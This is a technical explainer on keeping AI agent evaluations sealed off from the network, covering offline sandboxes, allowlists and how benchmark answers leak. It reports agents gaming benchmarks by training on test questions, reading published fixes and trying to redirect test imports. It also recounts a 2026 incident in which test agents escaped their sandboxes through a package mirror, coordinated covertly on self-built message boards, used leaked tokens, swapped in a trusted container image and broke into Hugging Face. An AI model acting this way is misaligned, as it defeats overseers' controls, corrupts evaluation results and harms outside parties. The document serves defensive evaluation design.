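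System packages are programs and libraries that belong to the operating system, such as compilers. Debian and Ubuntu usually install them with `apt-get`, which resolves dependencies as pip and npm do but isn't affected by a cutoff set in either. A sandbox could therefore combine a Python library from 2024 with a system library from this month. The simplest remedy is to install system packages when building the image. Reflection puts the operating system and common tools in shared base layers and adds each task's dependencies and source code on top, so a machine that runs many tasks has less to download.

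Reflection's machines also fetch parts of an image only when a program needs them. This can cause network traffic while the agent is working, even if every package is in the image. The host machine fetches these parts, so the sandbox needs no internet access.

System packages that an agent installs during a run may be missing when its work is scored. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building software projects, the agent has network access and may install anything, including with `apt-get`. The harness then runs the tests in a fresh container that keeps none of those installs and may have no network. The agent must write every installation step into a test script, but a script that calls `apt-get` can't download anything without a network. A mirror available during both the run and scoring would solve this.

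Some tasks need whole container images, for example when the agent has to work with a database in a separate container. Downloading them inside the sandbox would require access to an image registry. Reflection instead keeps the images on the host machine and attaches them to the sandbox as read-only storage, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection or registry credentials.

The same approach would suit model weights, the large files that hold a trained model's parameters. One copy on the host could serve many sandboxes. If a task specifies its model, the evaluator can download the weights in advance and record the exact revision, since a model's owner on Hugging Face can replace the files without renaming the model. If the agent is free to choose a model, it needs either a large collection prepared in advance or a connection to Hugging Face. Zarov and colleagues allowed the connection for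 their machine-learning tasks, under the rule described earlier that permits models and blocks datasets. A Hugging Face cache would need the same rule, because an agent could otherwise fetch a benchmark's answers through the cache.

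## When can an evaluation run fully offline?

An evaluation can run offline if the sandbox already contains everything the agent and the tests will need, and if something outside the sandbox can call the model. Packages built into the image are usually enough for fixing a bug, but not for researching a question on the web.

### Where the model calls come from

"Offline" describes only the sandbox. If the model runs on its developer's servers, every step still sends the developer the task description and much of what the agent has read. An evaluator who wants no outside traffic has to run an open-weight model on local machines. Other evaluators have to decide which program calls the model and what else that program can reach.

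On Hawk, the trusted harness process, or runner, calls the model from outside the sandbox, so these calls still work when the sandbox's network is cut off. According to METR, even the runner doesn't hold the model developer's API key (the secret that authorizes the calls), and Hawk rejects any evaluation whose configuration sets one. The runner uses a short-lived token to log in to an internal gateway, and the sandbox never receives the gateway's address.

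Hawk's arrangement requires a scaffold that can run separately from its tools. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex normally call the model and run commands from the same machine. An evaluator who wants to test one of these agents the way people use it may have to put the whole program in the sandbox, which then needs a connection to the model.

SplitBench (Houlamy and colleagues) connects the agent to its model through a relay in a separate container. The agent's program sends its model requests to the relay, which adds the API key and forwards them. By default, the relay forwards only inference requests, which ask the model to generate a reply. If a task permits no websites, the agent can reach the outside network only through the relay.

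*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement for a benchmark that tests how well agents forecast world events. The scaffold runs in the sandbox, and the network rules let it reach only the model providers' addresses. Those addresses give access to more than inference. Houlamy and colleagues point out that providers also offer file storage, so an agent with access to a shared account could leave a file for a later run to read. SplitBench's relay can distinguish that request from a model call, which address rules can't do.

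| | Hawk | SplitBench | FutureSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model calls start | In a trusted runner outside the sandbox | In the sandbox | In the sandbox |
| The sandbox's path to the model | None | A relay that forwards only inference by default | The provider's own address |
| Where to block the provider's other services | In the runner | In the relay | In the scaffold |

### Search and code execution on the provider's servers

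A provider-hosted search runs on the provider's servers, whereas an ordinary command runs in the sandbox. The harness lists the search tool in its request to the model, and the provider then runs the query, gives the results to the model and sends back a reply that draws on them. The search traffic therefore doesn't pass through the sandbox's firewall, DNS filter or proxy. Hosted code execution also bypasses these controls, because the code runs on the provider's machines under the provider's network rules.

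Evaluators therefore have to disable these tools separately from the network. SplitBench's relay blocks them by default, and Houlamy and colleagues warn that enabling them allows traffic that the network policy doesn't cover. FutureSim disables the scaffold's WebSearch and WebFetch tools and blocks commands such as `curl`.

On Hawk, the agent can't change the trusted runner's requests, so the evaluator can turn off hosted tools just by leaving them out of those requests. If the scaffold is in the sandbox, an agent might edit its settings or write its own request to the provider, so a relay that checks each request is safer than a setting the agent can reach.

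### Sandboxes without a network card

On Hawk deployments that use Nitro virtual machines, a strict sandbox that uses no network also has no network card by default. With no card, the agent can't exploit a mistake in the card's firewall rules. However, much software expects a network even when it communicates only with other programs on the same machine, and METR lists several things that change:

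- **The machine's own name.** The sandbox's hostname leads to an address it can't reach. A server has to listen on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, or on every address, written 0.0.0.0.
- **Name lookups.** Names of the task's services come only from the local file `/etc/hosts`, so programs have to use a service's short name.
- **The clock.** Amazon doesn't offer these machines its time-synchronization service, so the clock can drift.
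- **Size.** The virtual machine can have up to one virtual processor and 128 MiB of memory less than usual, which could affect a task that is already close to its limits.

A sandbox without a network card may still have network access, because Hawk can also carry its traffic through the host machine. In evaluations that give sandboxes access to the whole internet or a range of addresses this way, even a sandbox with several connected services has no card. Those services can communicate only over TCP, so a ping or UDP message between them fails. A connection to a port with no server behind it succeeds briefly before it closes, so a startup script that waits for a database's port to open may continue too soon. METR advises waiting until the database answers a real request. Tasks that need one service to scan another's ports have to run in a separate evaluation where the sandbox keeps its card.

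People are harder to test than agents under the same network restrictions. Hawk blocks human test sessions at the strict level because people log in to the sandbox over the network. They can log in at the standard level, but METR notes that anyone with a command line in the sandbox can connect the sandbox to their own computer, whatever the network policy. The human baseline for an offline task may therefore come from looser conditions than the agent's score.

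### A dated archive in place of the web

Some tasks need information that a list of packages can't cover. In FutureSim, agents predict events between January and March 2026, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister. They need news from before each event, but the live web now contains the outcomes. Goel and colleagues therefore built a local archive of 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. The articles come from Common Crawl News, which stores dated copies, so later edits don't change the archived text.

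The simulation starts on December 24, 2025, with about 7.12 million articles available, and repeats the same cycle for each day:

1. The agent searches the available articles and submits or revises its forecasts.
2. When it has finished, it calls a function named `next_day()`.
3. The environment adds the new day's articles to the folder that the sandbox can read.
4. The agent learns the outcome of any question resolved that day, along with its score.

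The search tool ignores requests for articles from later dates, and the sandbox can't read the benchmark's code or dataset. Goel and colleagues also considered the model that ranks articles by meaning, which finished training in mid-2025 and so couldn't rank an article higher because of events in 2026.

An earlier version used the Brave search engine with a date filter, but answers still leaked. On the simulated date of January 30, an agent searched for the favorites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a wiki page dated January 9 whose summary named all three medalists from the February race. The page had evidently changed after January 9. This is good evidence against relying on a live search engine's date filter, though Goel and colleagues describe only one such case in detail.

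Even a perfect date limit doesn't help if older articles reveal the answer. The researchers dropped a question about which country a health agency would review alongside the United States for measles in April 2026. GPT-5.5 had worked out that the answer, Mexico, could already be inferred from evidence available in November 2025.

The archive makes runs repeatable, unlike live searches. The task is still hard, and the best agent, GPT-5.5, ranked the correct outcome first on 25% of the 330 questions. But the archive contains only news articles, and a human forecaster would also consult other sources. A similar archive for coding would need documentation and forum posts from before each bug was fixed. Collecting them would be a lot of work for tasks that agents can often solve without them.

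### Is an offline score realistic?

The main argument against offline runs is that engineers and researchers use the web all the time, and an offline score doesn't measure how quickly an agent can find the right documentation. But a task taken from a public project's history has a published answer, so an online score partly measures whether the agent can find it. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs the benchmark without network access "to prevent cheating" and removes all version history from after the original bug report.

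The argument for offline runs is much stronger for old public bugs, because a model with internet access could look up the published fix, and an engineer fixing a new bug has no such fix to find. NVIDIA's experiment also suggests that losing access to documentation has little effect on performance on these tasks. The objection that offline runs are unrealistic is much more serious for research tasks, where finding and judging sources is part of the skill.

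The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a compromise in which a startup script uses the container's `/etc/hosts` file to block five GitHub domains and leaves the rest of the web available. Agents can still read online documentation, but the block is weak. Poolside's agents tried other routes after losing GitHub, and an agent with root access could edit the file. The Center also moves the original version history to a hidden directory, where an agent that searched the whole disk might find it. The Center acknowledges that its fixes may not be comprehensive.

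Cursor argues that the restriction should depend on what the benchmark measures. Jain supports closing the network for tasks from historical public repositories, but argues that "not every eval" should lose internet access, version history or both. Some evaluations test how well an agent uses the context around a real codebase, and broad access may be part of that task. Cursor prefers private tasks like those in CursorBench because agents can use their normal tools without finding a published fix. Jain asks evaluators to state their setup when they report a score.

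Scale AI also has private tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 1,865 problems, most of which aren't public. A held-out set comes from 12 repositories, and another set comes from 18 proprietary repositories that startups shared with Scale. Scale publishes results for the startup set but not the problems.

Morph, which sells access to coding models, lists lower scores on the startup tasks than on the public tasks for every model with both scores. GPT-5.4, for example, scores 59.1% on the public tasks and 43.4% on the startup tasks. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of looking up answers, because the startup tasks may be harder and models may remember public code from training. There are also only 276 startup tasks, so GPT-5.4's score on them has a margin of error of about six points.

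Private tasks seem the best option when web use is part of the skill being tested, but they have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check them for faults, which matters because many of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks turned out to be broken. Running private tasks on a remote model also exposes the code to the model's provider. Keeping the task description secret isn't enough if the project itself is public, because the fix for the task will be public too.

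### Offline grading on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro's network settings apply to grading, not to the agent's work. In v1, the `block_network` option disconnects the grading container, where the tests run, from the network. Scale released v2 on September 22, 2026. That version gives every grading container network access and has no offline option, as Ding, Tong and colleagues report in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026). The maintainers kept the connection because some Go tasks download modules during testing.

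V2 still keeps the agent offline while it works, according to Morph's summary of Scale's documentation, so the agent can't look up the fix and then submit it. However, the submitted code runs during the tests and could in principle use the grader's connection. SplitBench avoids this by running tests without a network, but it can't grade a task whose tests need one.

Ding and colleagues tested whether v1's offline option rejects good solutions. They took patches (sets of code changes) that the official grader had accepted and reran the tests in three setups. The first supplied the Go modules that a networked grader would have downloaded. The second blocked the network and supplied no modules. The third restored the extra modules that each patch had requested, except later versions of the project under repair, which might contain the fix. They ran each setup three times and counted a patch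 as wrongly rejected only if it failed every run in the second setup, passed every run in the other two and left a network error in the logs.

None of the 281 usable patches met that definition, but only 59 of them, all in Go and from 25 tasks, tested the effect of blocking the network. The other 222 were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, for which all three setups were identical.

If the true rejection rate is *p* and the patches are independent, the chance of seeing no rejections among 59 is (1 − *p*)^59. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.95%, so the result can't rule out a rate of 3%, the threshold the researchers set in advance. Ruling it out would take 99 independent patches with no rejections. Several patches address the same task, so they may not be independent. Treating the 25 tasks as the independent units gives an upper limit of 11.29% on the share of tasks with a rejection.

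Ding and colleagues observed no losses, but they consider a 3% risk unresolved and don't conclude that offline grading is safe. They didn't test V2. A follow-up on 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive because a reference solution (the benchmark's own correct answer) crashed in one of its ordinary runs.

Ding and colleagues' count of zero also excludes tasks that offline grading breaks completely, because a grader that fails the reference solution can't fairly judge any other. Of the 91 Go tasks across the two samples, five had reference solutions that failed when the network was blocked but passed when their modules were available.

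Storing the reference solution's modules in the grading container only partly fixes this. The researchers tested this approach on 11 tasks chosen because their reference solutions changed Go dependencies. The reference solution passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 previously accepted alternative patches failed. In one task, patches from three models used versions of a library that the reference solution didn't need. All six failed patches passed once the researchers added the modules each one required.

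These tasks were selected deliberately, so 6 in 15 isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs. The result does show that checking whether the reference solution passes is too weak a test of an offline grader. Ding and colleagues recommend also rerunning alternative solutions that the networked grader accepted. Supplying each patch's own modules after the agent has finished looks like a good remedy, but they haven't yet shown that the grader would still reject incorrect solutions.

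## How do answers leak through sites that are allowed?

An agent can get answers without breaking any network rule because permitted sites serve far more than the files the evaluator had in mind. An agent allowed to install packages can install the release that contains the fix it was asked to write. If it can download models, it can often download the test set from the same host, and if it can clone a project, it can read the maintainers' solution.

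| Kind of site | What the evaluator wants from it | What else it serves | What agents have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Libraries the task needs | Later releases of the project under repair | Installed the newest release and read its source |
| Dataset hub | Model weights | Benchmark copies, reference solutions, hidden tests, models trained on the answers | Trained a model on a benchmark's test questions |
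| Code host | One repository | Merged fixes, forks, issue threads, search interfaces | Downloaded the official fix |

### Package registries serve later releases

A bug fix in an open-source library usually ships in the next release, which the registry keeps alongside the older ones. Most Python and JavaScript packages contain readable source code, so an agent can download the new release and compare it with its own copy. The source archive may also include the project's updated tests, which can be the same hidden tests used for scoring.

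CAISI found that o3 read the source code of later releases. It also tried to make the tests import the newly installed version instead of the code it was supposed to repair, for example by adding a file that Python runs at startup. None of these attempts worked in CAISI's logs, but if one had, o3 could have passed without reading the fix.

Answers can leak through package registries even when code hosts are blocked. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 307 tasks from 43 real projects. In each task, the agent had to replace a library that had known security flaws without breaking the project. The researchers blocked GitHub and three services that serve copies of its files, but left the package registries open because the agent needed newer libraries. About 25 of the 43 projects are themselves libraries published on those registries, with later releases that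 could show which library version the maintainers chose and how they adapted their code. Nobody knows whether the agents looked at these releases, because the researchers didn't keep Claude Code's transcripts.

A date cutoff at the package mirror would stop this leak in an ordinary bug-fixing task, but in VulnBump it would also remove the newer libraries the agent is supposed to install. VulnBump needs a narrower rule that hides only later releases of the project under repair.

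A rule for one package can miss copies of it under other names. For example, pip contains its own copy of `requests`, a Python library that appears in SWE-bench. A mirror that hides later releases of `requests` could still supply the newer code inside a later release of pip. Ubuntu also distributes `requests` as a system package, which a rule for PyPI doesn't cover.

Refusing every version of the project can break legitimate installs. The testing tool pytest, also in SWE-bench, has many add-ons that list it as a dependency. If the sandbox's copy of pytest doesn't satisfy an add-on's requirements, pip will try to download another version from the mirror and fail. It's usually better to permit releases from before the task's date and hide the later ones.

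### Go's module proxy serves unreleased commits

The leak can be more precise for projects written in Go, because the public proxy for Go modules (Go's name for packages) serves a project's later commits as well as its releases, as Zarov and colleagues found with SWE-rebench V2.

An agent can get the fix from the Go module proxy even if GitHub is blocked, because the proxy sends it the module's source code directly. Go's installer accepts a pseudo-version, which identifies an unreleased commit by its time and the start of its hash. It also accepts a branch name, such as `main`, and finds the newest commit, so the agent doesn't need to know which commit contains the fix.

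Suppose the maintainers merged a fix on March 18 and published their next release in June. The June release mixes the fix with three months of other changes, but an agent can download the project from the module proxy as it stood just before and just after the merge. The difference between those two versions is the fix.

Rules that deny the project and its forks (copies under other owners' accounts, often with the same release tags), as Zarov and colleagues' do, are easy to get wrong because one project can have several names:

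- **Forks.** Go names most modules after the address of their repository, so a fork has a different name from the original. A popular project may have thousands of forks, and people can create more after the evaluator writes the list.
- **Several modules.** One repository can contain more than one module. From version 2 onward, a module's name normally ends in a suffix such as `/v2`.
- **Capital letters.** In requests to the proxy, Go writes a capital letter as an exclamation mark followed by the small letter. A rule that uses the ordinary spelling won't match.

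Permitting only the modules a task needs is safer, if the evaluator knows which ones those are. A mirror could also filter by date, since the module proxy reports a time for each version. This would hide most later forks without the evaluator having to list them. However, the time comes from the commit, and whoever creates a commit can set its date.

### Dataset hubs serve the benchmark beside the model

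Hugging Face serves models and datasets from the same host name, so an allowlist of host names can't allow one without the other. A model's address has the form `huggingface.co/owner/name`, while a dataset's begins with `huggingface.co/datasets/`.

An agent that downloads a benchmark's dataset may get everything it needs to cheat. For example, the public dataset for SWE-bench Verified has one column for the official fix to each task and another for the hidden tests that the scorer adds.

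A proxy that allows Hugging Face models but blocks datasets, like Zarov and colleagues' proxy, has to apply that rule on the main site. The files come from separate servers whose addresses contain hashes instead of readable names, so a rule there can't easily tell a model from a dataset. The wildcard `*.huggingface.co` is also risky because it would include `datasets-server.huggingface.co`, which returns individual rows of a dataset.

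Hugging Face lets an owner "gate" a dataset so that only users who have been granted access can download it, but this protects only the owner's copy. Han and colleagues point out that any user with access can upload an ungated copy. The copies of Humanity's Last Exam that their search agents found came from third parties, so a rule that blocked only the official dataset would have missed them.

Refusing all datasets is impossible when finding training data is part of the task. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents a small language model, internet access and 10 hours on one GPU. The agents had to train the model to score higher on a chosen benchmark. They could use any data except the benchmark's test questions, and a language model reviewed their work for violations. In an extended set of runs, it flagged 23 cases across five agents. The documented violations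 took several forms:

- **The test set itself.** MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them.
- **A misleading label.** The dataset for BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools, has a subset called "train" that actually contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it repeatedly. Rank and colleagues say the agent often failed to recognise the problem, so this may have been a mistake.
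- **A derived dataset.** Claude Opus 4.6 loaded a general collection of coding exercises that included problems derived from HumanEval, the benchmark it was training for.

A path rule could block the GPQA and BFCL datasets by name, but it probably wouldn't catch the coding collection, whose name doesn't mention HumanEval. To find cases like that, an evaluator would have to compare the contents of permitted datasets with the test questions.

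*BAITBENCH* (2026) describes a preliminary test that removed PostTrainBench's four explicit prohibitions, including the one on training with test data. Agents then cheated in four of five runs. The sample is very small, but since the hub was open in both versions, the result suggests that PostTrainBench's low rate of violations depended partly on the prompt.

### Permitted models can contain the answers

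If a rule allows models but blocks datasets, an agent can still download a model trained on the answers. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to process millions of items cheaply, for example by training a small model. One task was to detect AI-written text in RAID, a public dataset. The agents had internet access through a proxy that blocked known copies of the datasets and known models trained on their labels.

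In one of 60 runs, GLM 5.3 Flash downloaded a ready-made detector trained partly on RAID. Hugging Face was blocked, so the agent got the detector from ModelScope, another site that hosts models. The proxy used a blocklist, which permits every site not on it. A default-deny allowlist without ModelScope would have stopped this download, but if a permitted hub had hosted the same detector, a rule allowing all models from that hub would have let it through.

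The detector scored 0.857, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sonthalia and colleagues note that a clean run by Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 0.925. A fairer comparison is GLM 5.3 Flash's own average of 0.742 in the two runs they kept. The download probably helped, but two runs are too few to measure by how much. The researchers replaced the contaminated run with a new one under an updated blocklist.

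Sometimes the answer is a model that has already been trained. In PostTrainBench, Kimi K2.5 failed repeatedly to train the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, then submitted the instruction-tuned version, which the model's developer had already trained to follow requests. A rule that permits all models, or all models from that developer, can't prevent this, so the evaluator has to permit the base model by name.

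Model repositories can also hold files other than weights. A user could upload a benchmark's answers to one, by mistake or for convenience, and a rule based on the word "datasets" in the path wouldn't block them.

Blocking the hub doesn't remove copies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found medical benchmark questions on exam-preparation sites and forums. For 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical exams, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer. They also caution that opening a benchmark's page doesn't prove that an agent saw the answers, which may be stored separately from the questions.

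Answers that a model can't read on one site may be available on another. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model found another copy of the answers to BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, on Hugging Face when its web tool couldn't process the original file. Anthropic later identified 11 unintended solutions in its multi-agent results on the benchmark. With an updated blocklist, the multi-agent system still solved eight of those problems, so the corrected score fell by only about a quarter of a point.

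*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) explains why such repairs can give false confidence. Evaluators usually accept a repair if the recorded cheat no longer works and a reference solution still passes. Passing both checks shows that one route is closed, but the same answer may still be available by another.

### Code hosts serve the fix and the discussion around it

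When a task comes from a public project, the project's code host usually has the most direct answer. On GitHub, the merged pull request (the change that the maintainers accepted) shows the edited lines and often the added tests. The issue thread may contain a diagnosis or a suggested patch. Forks under other owners' names can also include the fix. GitHub's programming interface, at `api.github.com`, lets an agent search for commits and read files without opening the project's web pages.

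Such lookups can account for much of a benchmark's success rate. In SWE-rebench V2, Zarov and colleagues traced 11 of the 19 perfect scores to network fetches.

Permitting only the requests needed to clone one repository is much safer than permitting all of GitHub, but it still gives the agent everything in that repository, including commits made after the task's date. Git lists the commits to fetch in the body of the request, so the path is the same for an old commit and for the one containing the fix. GitHub also stores commits from pull requests in the original repository, where git can fetch them even if the maintainers never merged them. A proxy that checks only methods and paths can't distinguish these fetches from an ordinary clone.

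GitHub's API can be even harder to allow only in part. Its GraphQL version receives every query as a `POST` to a single path, whether the user wants to read an issue or write a comment. GraphQL requires a login, so the simplest protection is to keep GitHub credentials away from the agent and leave `api.github.com` off the allowlist.

An evaluator can block the whole code host, but some tasks need it for setup. Pasiunaite and colleagues exempted two VulnBump projects from their GitHub block for this reason. For those two, they blocked GitHub only in Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which doesn't stop a shell command from reaching it. Changing the network policy after setup, as Zarov and colleagues do, avoids this gap.

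Blocking a site completely can also remove legitimate help. VulnBump's agents could read changelogs and migration guides on other websites, but not release notes on GitHub. A human engineer upgrading the same library would read those notes. The evaluator could save the relevant notes in the sandbox, although choosing them in advance may reveal which version the agent should use.

### Why a list of host names isn't enough

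All these leaks happen because allowing a host name permits much more than a task needs. One entry for GitHub permits every public repository, and one for PyPI permits every version of every package. Evaluators often choose these sites for how much they hold, because nobody can predict every library an agent will need.

An agent can reach sites that the allowlist excludes through a permitted service that fetches material for its users. If a permitted service stores material, one run can leave information there for another. Ghosh says that Tracekit Box controls which hosts an agent contacts but doesn't evaluate what the agent sends to an allowed host.

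Houlamy and colleagues include both problems in a broader category called access-policy misuse, which none of the evaluation frameworks they compared fully prevents.

Finer rules can largely solve the first problem if the evaluator knows what the task needs. To solve the second, the evaluator must also know what the service can do for its users. A server that only returns a fixed set of files is safer than a service with accounts, uploads or remote fetching, even if both supply the same package.

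### A worked allowlist for reproducing a machine-learning result

The names and dates in this example are invented. On September 12, 2025, researchers post a paper about a better way to train a small language model. An agent receives the paper and the training data and must submit a model trained by the same method. The harness scores that model on hidden test questions.

The agent needs Python packages, the weights of `example-lab/base-model` and a training library from the repository `example-lab/trainkit`. The evaluator starts with a plain list of host names:

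- **`pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`** supply the packages. They also supply later releases, one of which includes the paper's method as a ready-made function.
- **`huggingface.co`, `us.aws.cdn.hf.co` and `cas-server.xethub.hf.co`** supply the base model. They also supply the test questions with their answers, and the finished model that the paper's authors trained.
- **`github.com`** supplies the training library. It also has the authors' code for the paper, forks of that code and a discussion of the exact settings they used.

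The evaluator first sets the proxy to permit only requests that read data, plus the `POST` that git needs for cloning. This stops the agent from pushing code to GitHub or uploading files to Hugging Face, but the agent can still download every answer available on the allowed sites.

Next, the evaluator restricts paths. The proxy now permits only files from `example-lab/base-model` on Hugging Face and only the two paths for cloning `example-lab/trainkit` on GitHub. These rules block access to the test set, the finished model and the authors' own code, including copies under unfamiliar names. The evaluator leaves all package names open on PyPI because the agent may choose its own libraries.

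The evaluator has to limit content by date differently on each site. For packages, the evaluator replaces the two PyPI hosts with a mirror that shows only files uploaded before September 12, 2025. For the model, the permitted path includes a revision, the identifier of one fixed version. A clone's path can't include a date limit, so the evaluator instead permits a GitHub archive of the project at a chosen commit, because the archive's address includes the commit's identifier. The archive downloads from a second host, `codeload.github.com`, which needs an equally narrow rule.

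The table shows how far each step gets, with each column adding to the rules before it:

| What the agent could reach | Host names only | Read-only methods | Chosen paths and repository | Dates and fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to GitHub or Hugging Face | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Test questions with answers on Hugging Face | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| The authors' finished model | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
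| The authors' code for the paper | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| A later `trainkit` commit with the method | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| A later package with the method | Open | Open | Open | Closed |

The final rules make downloads less convenient. Hugging Face's software normally requests a model's `main` branch, which the proxy will block, so the task has to tell the agent which revision to request. The archive from GitHub has no version history, and an ordinary `git clone` will fail. Without instructions on both, a capable agent could waste much of its time on downloads.

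Once the evaluator has chosen one Hugging Face model revision and one GitHub commit, they can copy both into the sandbox before the run and remove those hosts from the allowlist. Only the package mirror then needs a network connection, because the packages are the only downloads not chosen in advance.

Answers could still leak if the method appeared in a package before the paper was posted, or in `trainkit` before the chosen commit. To reduce this risk, the evaluator could search for the first public trace of the method and set the cutoff before that date, provided the older packages still work.

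The test questions may also be older than the paper. Python packages can include data as well as code. The machine-learning library scikit-learn, for example, comes with several small datasets. If an old package contains this benchmark's test set, the date filter will let it through. The base model's training data may include the questions too.

If the mirror passes requests on to PyPI, an agent can still send messages out in the names of the packages it requests. A frozen snapshot prevents this. It also lets the evaluator search the stored packages for the test questions before the agent starts, which isn't practical with the whole of PyPI.

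## How did a package mirror become a route to the internet in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through the company's package mirror and broke into Hugging Face. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the mirror did because it had to fetch packages. The agents found flaws that let them use the mirror's connection for other purposes. Agents had been misusing the mirror since May, and OpenAI had rebuilt it only days before the attack.

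### One package server for many sandboxes

OpenAI described the set-up in a technical report on August 26. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. Agents installed software from internal mirrors instead of public registries. One mirror was JFrog's package server, Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted on its own machines. It worked as a pull-through cache, so agents could install packages nobody had anticipated.

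Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. Some could also read websites through a separate service called WebCache, under centrally enforced rules. OpenAI set the restrictions for each workload, so some runs had no internet access or tools, while others had limited browsing or package installation.

The July tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack that retrieves a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

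### May and June: notes, internet access and an outage

The problem began in training runs. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but the attempt left a file on the server. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note there for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found these notes the next day and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. The agents didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because the shared credential let them write files.

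On May 26, agents made Artifactory send requests to outside sites through server-side request forgery, a type of flaw that lets a client choose an address for the server to fetch. They relied partly on tips from the message board. The same day, agents in a different workload reached the internet through WebCache. They created a Hugging Face repository using access tokens that users of the site had accidentally published, then set up a small proxy on Hugging Face to relay their requests. OpenAI found no evidence linking this second episode to the July attack.

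A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run combined the shared credential with a flaw in how Artifactory renewed logins, and became administrators of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, after agents scanned the internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other systems. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

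The agents sent so much traffic that the server went down late on July 4. While investigating the outage the next day, staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator access. They took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running on July 6. The rebuild erased the message board. Staff also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

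### July 8 to 13: through the rebuilt server to Hugging Face

The repairs failed almost at once, because the agents found another unknown flaw in Artifactory besides the one OpenAI had just blocked. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), dates the first runs in its data to about 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached an outside website about three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8. Later that day, the agents also had a new message board.

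On July 9, agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application gave them a more flexible internet connection than Artifactory did. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents.

On July 11, agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, first to read passwords and keys from its servers and then to run their own commands. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code on 41 of those servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym.

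Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system without identifying the system's owner. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI traced the incident after an alert on July 19 flagged agents inside its own network using Artifactory's credentials in an unusual way. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

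### An indirect route past the firewall

On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound firewall rules blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet by sending its requests through Artifactory, which the rules permitted.

The sandbox had transitive access through a package service, Artifactory, because the firewall restricted the sandbox's own connections but not what Artifactory did next. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that evaluators usually judge an allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it, and that they should also ask what the agent could reach if it took over the allowed service.

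### A package server that agents could write to

Installers only download from a package mirror, but a pull-through cache also stores what its clients request, so it isn't read-only. On this server, other clients could see the stored names. Wijk and colleagues report that agents first noticed one another when they saw which files other sandboxes had fetched.

The first message board after the rebuild used the same property. Agents wrote messages as the names of made-up discussion pages and requested those pages, and Artifactory recorded the names. An agent that could only request files could therefore still leave messages for others. A larger board soon overtook this one.

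The larger board used the names of directories that agents created in the cache. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could create these directories with only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that removing the shared credential hadn't closed this route, because the rebuilt server accepted requests to create directories without a login.

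Write access also put the evaluations themselves at risk, since Artifactory supplied container images as well as packages. One agent got the server to store an image the agent had chosen under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. It aimed to replace the program it was supposed to attack with one it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any test used the substitute. If a test had used it, an agent could have passed without solving the task, and the evaluator would have had to question every result that relied on the mirror.

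### Separate runs that shared a server

OpenAI meant the agents in these evaluations to work alone. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 that used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

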